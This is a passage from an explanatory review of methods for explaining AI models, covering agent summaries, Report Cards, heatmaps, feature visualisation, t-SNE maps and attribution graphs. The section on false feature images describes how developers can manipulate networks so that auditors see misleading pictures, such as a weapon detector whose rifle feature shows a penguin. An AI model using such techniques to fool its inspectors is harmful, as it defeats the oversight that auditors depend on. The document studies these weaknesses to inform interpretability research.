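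The second agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The type of summary made no difference (38% and 37%, where guessing would give 20%), but how people reasoned did. The 20 who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, and the 11 who described imitation averaged 27%. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only the colours counted.

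There is fairly good evidence that a summary can fail because its maker misjudged the viewers, but in tests with people the effect appeared in only one of the two tasks. Even people who saw the matching summaries were wrong more often than right.

If viewers need to know an agent's goals, it may be better to show them directly. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents that kept separate estimates for different rewards, such as speeding up or driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw bar charts of how much of each reward the agent expected from an action. The charts helped them identify the agents' priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS did, although HIGHLIGHTS added some benefit when the priorities were nearly the same.

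### Written summaries of game-playing agents

Written summaries can describe general patterns in an agent's behaviour that viewers would otherwise have to work out from clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to write them. A set of rules first turns everything the agent observes and does into short captions, such as "turn left". The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then receives the captions from 50 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and writes ten summaries. The program ranks these by how close each is in meaning to the average of all ten and picks the fifth closest, as a compromise between general and specific.

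Six graduate students in reinforcement learning also described the agents after watching about two minutes of video of each. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the summaries. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". This looks like a confabulation, meaning a specific, fluent statement that nothing in the model or its input supports.

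The main study had 192 participants and three agents in a small grid world, where the task was to fetch a key and unlock a door. One agent had a wide view and succeeded in 93% of episodes. Another could see only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%. The third acted at random and never succeeded.

In the first task, participants watched two minutes of either the wide-view or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. They rated the written summary higher on all eight scales, including accuracy and completeness, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

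In the second task, each participant received either a text or a video summary of each of the three agents and had to match every summary to one of three 20-second recordings. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). However, the text group was significantly more confident than the video group about the short-sighted agent.

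The preference for text is therefore weak evidence that text conveys more. Some participants liked it because it explained why the agent acted. But the language model had only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so any motive in the text was an inference. The study also didn't test whether participants could predict what an agent would do in a new situation, which is harder than matching a summary to a recording.

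The published summary of the wide-view agent has several problems. It refers to 70 episodes when there were 50, perhaps confusing the number of episodes with the limit of 70 steps per episode. It says the agent has a "limited perception range" and recommends expanding that range, although this is the agent with the wider view. The language model was told to give figures such as success rates, but its summary never mentions that the agent sometimes fails. At a failure rate of 7%, the chance that 50 episodes contained no failures is less than 3%.

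### Several agents at once

When agents work together, summarising them one at a time also misses how their choices depend on each other. For example, two rescue robots might each be able to start with a fire or a victim. In 40 runs out of 100, the first robot goes to the fire and the second to the victim. In another 40 they do the reverse, and in the remaining 20 both go to the fire. Each robot goes to the fire in 60 runs, so separate charts of their most common choices would both highlight the fire. A reader would conclude that the robots usually go there together, which happens in only 20 runs. The importance charts in the previous section omit interactions in much the same way.

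Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared separate charts with a joint summary. They drew a Hasse diagram, in which each node is a task labelled with the robots that carried it out, and arrows show which tasks came before others. For each of the three most frequent joint plans, participants saw the diagram's contents as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules.

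Twenty people used both formats to answer questions such as which robots were most likely to complete a task. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the joint summary and 3.1 with the separate charts, a significant difference. However, they rated the joint summary higher only on completeness.

A joint summary also represents behaviour poorly when no plan is typical. In the largest search-and-rescue simulation, with nine robots and seven tasks, Boggess and colleagues obtained 100 different diagrams from 100 episodes. A summary of the three most frequent plans would cover only three episodes.

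### Report Cards for language models

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so a handful of sample answers covers very little of what it does. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) proposed written profiles instead, each with about ten entries on one topic. A card for high-school physics, for instance, lists a model's solid grasp of forces and motion and its misunderstanding of Newton's third law.

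Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the cards. It reads the questions and answers in small batches and drafts a description from each. The program adds each new description to the card until the text gets too long, after which Claude merges the two. Yang and colleagues found that reading all the answers at once tended to produce vaguer cards.

A matching game tested specificity, or whether a card describes one model rather than any model. A third language model receives two cards and two sets of answers to the same three questions, and must match each card to its set. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for some of the topics, next to two alternatives. One replaces the cards with a few sample answers from each model. The other assigns the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score.

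| Topic | Report Cards | Sample answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school world history | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Consenting to harmful changes to itself | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | – |

On each of the seven academic topics in the study, the cards beat the overall score by at most three percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair to the cards, because the score-based method also uses the correct answers. Still, most of the cards' benefit in this game on academic topics could have come from showing which model was stronger.

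Sample answers did better than cards on the last three topics, partly because models use recognisable phrases, such as "As an AI language model". When Yang and colleagues removed the style and kept the content, the cards did better.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers used Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into scores. They calculated one set from the models' actual answers and another by having a language model read pairs of cards and pick the better model. The card-based ratings matched the answer-based ones more closely than ratings based on a few sample answers did. But this is a looser kind of faithfulness than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it concerns how good a model is, not what produced its outputs. A card could get details wrong and still pass if it made the model seem about as good as it was.

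To test whether the cards were interpretable, 18 volunteers rated their clarity, relevance and informativeness. The 230 ratings averaged above 4 out of 5. The volunteers saw a question, the model's answer and an excerpt from the card, so they could judge whether the excerpt fit that answer but not whether the whole card fit the model.

### Checking summaries of transcripts

Records of language models at work are longer and messier than exam answers. Researchers often have another model label each step and then count the labels. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared such labels with those of one human annotator on 56 steps from eight runs. Agreement was low, with an F1 score of 0.45 for broad categories and 0.30 for specific actions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the human found them in 11 and 8. A profile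 based on the model's labels would therefore show the agent planning twice as often as one based on the human's. With only one annotator, it is hard to tell whether the model was wrong or the categories were unclear.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* is not necessarily representative. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, found high agreement between human and language-model ratings of chats on qualities such as empathy and proactivity. But the model made systematic errors when part of a chat was missing. In one case, the log lacked a reply from the service agent, and the model scored proactivity as 0. A human expert inferred from the context that the agent had made an effort and scored it as 1.

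A summary can also be accurate but leave out much of its source. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) measured accuracy and completeness separately, using conversations unrelated to AI behaviour. Human-written summaries of meetings scored 81 out of 100 for faithfulness to the source but only 15 for completeness. The best language models did substantially better overall than the human writers.

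### Failures too rare to appear

The most important omission may be a rare failure. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 95% chance that 50 simulations will contain no failures. Recording at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 runs. Yet a company that runs the agent a million times should expect about 1,000 failures.

A summary can still omit a failure that appears in the log. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) handle games too long for a language model to read at once by splitting the log into parts, summarising each part and then summarising the summaries. An event that happened once is lost if any round leaves it out. The matching game for Report Cards would hardly penalise the omission of a rare failure, since a mistake that affects one answer in 1,000 turns up in only about 0.3% of three-question quizzes.

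HIGHLIGHTS can select important states even when they rarely occur, but it calculates importance from the agent's own Q-values. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous will expect similar rewards from fleeing and from walking into one, so the method will tend to skip the moment before the agent's worst mistake. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise the states people care about, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. Disagreement videos never select a state in which both agents make the same mistake.

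Showing a rare event can also mislead, as the clip of the hesitant frog did. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, which they didn't do in their own videos.

Other methods search for unusual behaviour more deliberately. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that uses an algorithm modelled on evolution to alter the starting conditions and produce a varied set of clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users query an agent's behaviour and see matching videos. A user who suspects that a driving agent brakes too late can search for examples, but has to think of the problem first.

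## What do heatmaps and feature images show?

Heatmaps and feature images draw on a network's weights as well as its behaviour, whereas scores, curves and video clips describe only its behaviour. A heatmap marks the parts of one input that affected the output. A feature image is a synthetic picture that strongly activates one unit inside the network, either a single neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. Researchers developed both mainly for image classifiers, usually ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "white shark" and "broccoli".

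### Heatmaps from gradients

A classifier gives every class a score. To make a gradient heatmap for a photograph of a shark, a program takes the score for "white shark" and works out how much it would rise or fall if each pixel became very slightly brighter. It can do this for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network from the score to the image. It then colours each pixel according to the result. In symbols, the heatmap is

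E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. The lender's model from earlier sections approves a 25-year-old because they earn 60,000, but earning slightly more or less would make no difference, so the gradient for income is zero. Scores in neural networks can also level off. A method called integrated gradients reduces the problem by fading in the image from a blank one, averaging the gradients along the way, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two images.

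Even a perfectly accurate heatmap shows only which part of an image influenced the network's output, not which features of that part mattered. If it highlights a dog's head, the network may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* as answering "where" but not "what".

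A heatmap doesn't show how the model combined the highlighted parts either. The two small models that had identical importance charts, f = x1·x2 and g = (x1 + x2)/2, can also have identical heatmaps. At the input (1, 1), the gradients are 1 and 1 for f, and 1/2 and 1/2 for g, but programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

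By 2018 there were many ways to compute heatmaps, and people often chose between them by how sensible the pictures looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't rely on looks. ("Saliency map" is another name for this kind of heatmap.)

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains what it learned should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues tried this on a large ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

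| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Heatmap changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients | Heatmap changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values | Outline of the object remains, but positive and negative values get scrambled |
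| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | No change |

The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise the labels of its training images, but on new images it does no better than guessing. Gradient and GradCAM heatmaps again changed substantially. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

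The results for methods that multiply by the input arise because the background of a digit image has the value zero. The product there is zero whatever the network does, so the shape of the digit appears in the heatmap automatically. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar. Someone who sees the outline of a bird and the answer "bird" can easily believe that the outline explains the answer.

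These tests can only rule methods out. A heatmap that depends on the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels, and a correct heatmap may still not help people, which researchers examined in a separate experiment in 2026. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that researchers had come to understand the reliability of heatmaps relatively well, and that failed tests had led to better methods. They thought feature images still lacked a similar check.

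### How to make a feature image

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit in the model responds to. The program starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. If this works, the result for a unit that responds to feathers is a picture full of feathers.

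Without further constraints, the result usually looks like noise to a person, even though it activates the unit very strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, which penalises unnatural images:

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some regularisers penalise fine-grained patterns. Researchers also commonly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The best-known method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, combines both ideas. Researchers can also search only among the outputs of a network trained to generate realistic pictures, but then they can't tell which details come from that network and which from the one under study.

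Regularisers make an image easier to read but reduce the activation it produces. Fel and colleagues measured this on a modern classifier. When they removed the random cropping, added noise and transparency mask from their own method, the target class's score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. A published image is therefore a compromise between readability and activation, and partly reflects the researcher's idea of what an image should look like.

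### Do feature images help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people could predict a unit's response after seeing feature images made with Olah's method. Each question showed nine images that strongly activated a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier, and nine that produced very low activation. Participants then saw two new photographs, one of each kind, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly.

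In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time (± 4) when the examples were feature images; guessing would give 50%. They were right 92% of the time (± 2) and answered about 3.7 seconds faster when the examples were photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results and found no significant difference between experts and beginners. Even when participants saw just one example, they did better with photographs (73%) than with feature images (64%).

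Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network handles real images. Supporters of feature images argued more convincingly that photographs contain misleading correlations. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a feature image might show only the eye.

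Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If feature images isolate the cause of a unit's response, they should be especially useful for this task.

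Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. People who saw feature images were right 68 ± 4% of the time, compared with 60 ± 3% for people who saw no examples. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with photographs, with photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and with a mixture of photographs and feature images. The differences between the kinds of examples were not significant. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only one to six percentage points better than the online participants.

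So feature images conveyed some information, but there was no sign of the special causal information that supporters had claimed they provide. The test was limited because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye and leave the rest of the face visible, and because all the units came from one network.

### Larger models and a harder test

A larger network has more room to give each property its own unit, so one might hope its units would be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using a version of the 2020 task to compare nine networks. The networks had 7 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

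None of the newer networks was easier to understand than Inception V1, which was by then almost a decade old. Participants got about 80% right for every network when the examples were photographs. Feature images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with them. The researchers left two vision transformers, a newer type of network, out of the feature image tests because there was no generally accepted way to make feature images for that type.

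Most worryingly, people did much worse on a slightly harder version of the task. The original test photographs were the ones with the very highest and lowest activations in ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers instead chose test photographs from the 99th percentile, which still produce a much stronger response than most. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as examples, and fell almost to chance when they had feature images. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but had learned little about how it responds to slightly less extreme images.

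Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) revised the method behind these numbers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They suspected that people could solve the two-photograph task by elimination, using the low-activation examples to reject one option. They replaced the high-activation examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still got 60.0% right for one network and 53.6% for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed the 2023 study's ranking of the two networks.

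Elimination probably inflated the earlier scores, but it can't fully explain why photographs beat feature images, because photographs also did better in the 2020 experiment when participants saw only examples with high activation.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two open tasks, in which participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active and described the feature in words. They also tested features found with sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Participants saw a feature image, nine photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. After quality checks, the data covered 377 people and six networks.

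In the clicking task, participants score 50 for clicking a spot with average activation and 100 for clicking the spot with the highest. The median score was 86 for a conventional network trained on labelled images, but 71 to 80 for four similarly sized "foundation models", which developers use as a starting point for many tasks. Models that were better at other tasks did not tend to score higher. This result, from a better task and better-chosen features, supports the 2023 conclusion that better models aren't automatically easier to understand. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score.

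The "correct" spot in this task came from a heatmap, so the test depends on the heatmap being right. The researchers checked this by scoring the clicks again with a second heatmap method, and the networks ranked in broadly the same order. But the researchers always showed all three kinds of picture together, so we can't tell from the results how much the feature images contributed.

### Networks that produce false feature images

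Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built networks whose feature images are wrong. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. Their method adds a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the half-finished images produced during feature visualisation. Telling them apart is easy because the half-finished images start as noise and never look quite like photographs.

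A new unit then receives signals from both the feather unit and the doughnut unit. When the input is a photograph, the detector pushes the doughnut signal below zero, and the network sets it to zero, as it does with any negative number. When the input is synthetic, the detector removes the feather signal in the same way. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature image shows a doughnut.

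With a small variation, Geirhos and colleagues made units' feature images show the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every feature image in the last layer of Inception V1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same feature image without changing that network's accuracy.

An inspector could find these tricks by looking for extra parts in the network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed how to manipulate the pictures by adjusting only the existing weights. Since feature visualisation starts from a known kind of noise, they train the network so that its gradients lead from that noise to a picture of their choice, while penalising any change in its activations for real photographs.

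They tried this on a weapon detector that they had trained to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who made an image of the relevant feature would normally see a rifle and might discover the flaw. After the manipulation, the image showed a penguin. The feature still picked out rifles as well as before, and the detector recognised 98% of other weapons, down from 99%. On some other networks, only parts of the chosen picture appeared.

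Looking at real photographs is a good defence here. None of the 100 test photographs that most strongly activated the rifle feature contained a penguin, and most of them were the same as before the manipulation. But Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate a unit's top photographs too. Both attacks require control over the network, so they matter mainly when a developer has a reason to deceive an auditor.

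### Ordinary networks and the limits of a maximum

Honest developers could still get misleading feature images. To investigate this, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified Inception V1. If a feature image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were on a scale where 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical for photographs of different classes.

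In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, where an image made for "cat" had about as much in common with photographs of cats as with photographs of pizza. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature images don't explain how networks process natural images. This is strong evidence against using them for that purpose, though it comes from one network, one method and units in the last layer.

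They also proved a theorem about any method that looks for the input that activates a unit most. It makes the generous assumption that we know exactly which inputs give the unit's highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. We then have to predict the unit's activation for some other input. A simple strategy is to always guess halfway between those two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

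According to the theorem, no strategy is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with exactly the same extremes for which the strategy's largest error is at least half the range. As a simplified example, suppose two units respond to the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Both have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. The first unit's activation stays near 0 until the brightness reaches 0.9 and then rises sharply, while the second's rises sharply at once and is near 1 from a brightness of 0.1 onwards. Both units have a white pixel as their feature image, but for medium grey the first unit's activation is nearly 0 and the second's is nearly 1.

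It doesn't help to know that the network was trained in the usual way, or that a unit's activation never falls as its inputs increase. We can't even be sure of predicting whether an activation will be closer to its maximum or minimum. A guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so feature images may still be useful in practice. It doesn't establish how common such awkward pairs of units are in trained networks, and the participants who got 82% right in 2020 clearly learned something from the images. It also leaves open what people can predict if they combine a feature image with other evidence, such as photographs from across the whole range of activations. Photographs from the top of the range alone have much the same weakness as feature images, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy in the harder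 version of the 2023 test. Written labels may share this weakness, since people and programs often base them on the same photographs.

### Feature images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature images can accept most of this. Geirhos and colleagues themselves consider the images useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming an explanation of it. For example, Fel and colleagues noticed faint "phantom" objects in the feature images of one network and inferred that the network was not very sensitive to hue. They suggested that this was because developers commonly alter the colours of training images. One could test the inference about hue by changing the colours of photographs and checking whether the outputs stay the same. The conclusion would then not depend on the feature image.

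Defenders can also argue that the experiments of 2020 to 2023 tested an old method. Fel and colleagues proposed a better one, MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase that determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly by the phases. MACO fixes the strengths at their average values in real photographs and adjusts only the phases, so the fine-grained noise that spoils feature images of modern networks can't build up.

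In a test of MACO, 174 people did a task similar to the one with hidden squares. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, depending on the version. Images made with Olah's method gave no significant improvement. This is good evidence that the method of making the images matters, but all the units stood for named classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli", which are probably easier to recognise than units in the middle of a network. The study also didn't test photographs, so it doesn't show that MACO has overcome the main finding of 2020.

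*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls for a similar study of meaningful directions in the activations instead of single neurons. Colin and colleagues used MACO images for such directions in 2026, but they had no comparison group that saw only photographs.

Fel and colleagues warn that a network may rely on patterns that don't occur in natural photographs, and that MACO could hide these patterns by forcing images to look natural. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO images of modern networks still tended to repeat the same pattern across the picture, which made them hard to interpret.

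VITAL adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real images, instead of seeking the highest activation. The real images come from a chosen set, such as photographs of a class or the patches that activate a unit most. Matching the distribution discourages a picture covered in beaks, which would have far too many high values for "beak". Görgün and colleagues also give more weight to activations that affect the unit, because otherwise the grass behind many birds could end up in the image for a beak.

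The results look much more like recognisable objects, although complex arrangements of objects remain difficult. But they depend on the real images the researcher starts with. If a unit responds to both beaks and bottle openers and the starting set contains only birds, the finished image will probably show a beak.

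## Can maps and circuit diagrams show how the parts work together?

Researchers use maps to show how a network arranges its activations for many inputs, and circuit diagrams to trace how some parts of a computation affect others. Heatmaps and feature images don't show how the parts of a network relate to each other, because a heatmap covers only one input and a feature image covers only one unit.

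### Maps of activations

One layer of a language model may produce thousands of numbers, called activations, for each input. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A map reduces these points to two dimensions. For example, a researcher might plot the activations for 1,000 hotel reviews and find that the positive and negative reviews form two separate clusters.

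The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and uses these two as axes. It preserves the largest differences, but two groups that differ only in directions the map leaves out will overlap. For this reason, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) calls PCA unsuitable for finding clusters and recommends the methods t-SNE and UMAP instead.

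These try to keep neighbours together instead of preserving distances. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a share of i's neighbourhood:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the original space, and the sum runs over all points except i. The program uses a slightly different formula to calculate shares for the points on the page, then moves those points until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible.

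The program chooses σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally large on the map. The gaps between groups are also unreliable in t-SNE and UMAP, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers commonly interpret them.

Even when a map shows two clearly separate clouds, we can learn little from it about how separate the groups really are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can have exactly the same t-SNE map. Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 10 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. If we add 10,000 to both squared distances, the distances become about 100.0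 and 100.5, and the groups almost disappear. But adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's formula for neighbourhood shares by the same factor. That factor cancels out, so the shares and the map stay the same.

Bergam and colleagues took genetic data from 2,638 cells and built a second dataset with much weaker clusters. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were practically indistinguishable. They also proved that t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the others, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice, outliers often end up inside a cluster. In one simulation, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed two clusters on the map.

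Every flat map has some distortion. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, thousands can. A map also doesn't show what the network does with the differences. The layers after the one in the hotel review map might make no use of the gap between the two clouds.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplifications of this kind in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by making models use them. They studied attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a language model. Each token gets two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The model takes the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the current token's query.

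The researchers trained small models to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To pick the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to a few dimensions, using a method closely related to PCA, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The simplified keys and queries captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed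 for unfamiliar cases. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

Another simplification forced the model to take information only from the best-matching token. The simplified model behaved like the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so slightly overstated the original's ability.

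Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Flattening the attention changed more of the predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest when the original model correctly predicted a word that had appeared earlier in the code. Flattening one part of the attention left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs are not always a problem. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

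### How to draw an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known method for making one. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

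**Replacing neurons with features.** A language model alternates attention layers with layers of neurons. The researchers replace the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what the neuron layers compute from their inputs, not just to rewrite activations. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Some features respond to mentions of Texas, and others raise the probability of a particular output, such as "Austin".

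In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore add error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoder got wrong on the prompt being studied. The outputs then match the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes are defined to fill every gap, and nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

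A graph's replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four recent transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the best one scored 0.62, so 38% of the influence started at error nodes. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most. The same design scored 0.90 for completeness.

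*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a circuit study in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the part the researchers could interpret depended on a part they couldn't.

The program holds attention fixed. It records how much information each token received from each of the others when the original model processed the prompt, and treats these amounts as given. The total input to any feature is then a simple sum, so the program can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. But the graph can't show why information moved from one token to another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marked B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model had determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their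 graphs "essentially useless".

**Calculating the links.** The link from a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection with attention held fixed. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, the link is 2.

A feature becomes active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Suppose "say Austin" receives 2 from "Texas" and 2 from "say a capital". With a threshold of 3, it is active only when both inputs are present, while with a threshold of 1, either is enough. A diagram with two arrows looks the same in both cases, so it can hide an interaction just as an importance chart can.

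Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program prunes the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output and discarding the least influential nodes. To count indirect influence, it ignores the signs of the link weights and scales the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. It then puts the scaled weights in a matrix A and computes A + A² + A³ + …, where Aⁿ gives the influence along paths of n links.

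Pruning a graph typically removes about nine tenths of its nodes and cuts the share of the behaviour it explains by 20%. The trade-off gets worse as the graph gets smaller. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58.

The graph also omits inactive features, which sometimes matter most. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, we need to know that these features are off, but they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

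Researchers look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and merge related features into groups called supernodes. In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin", so the model apparently combined two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

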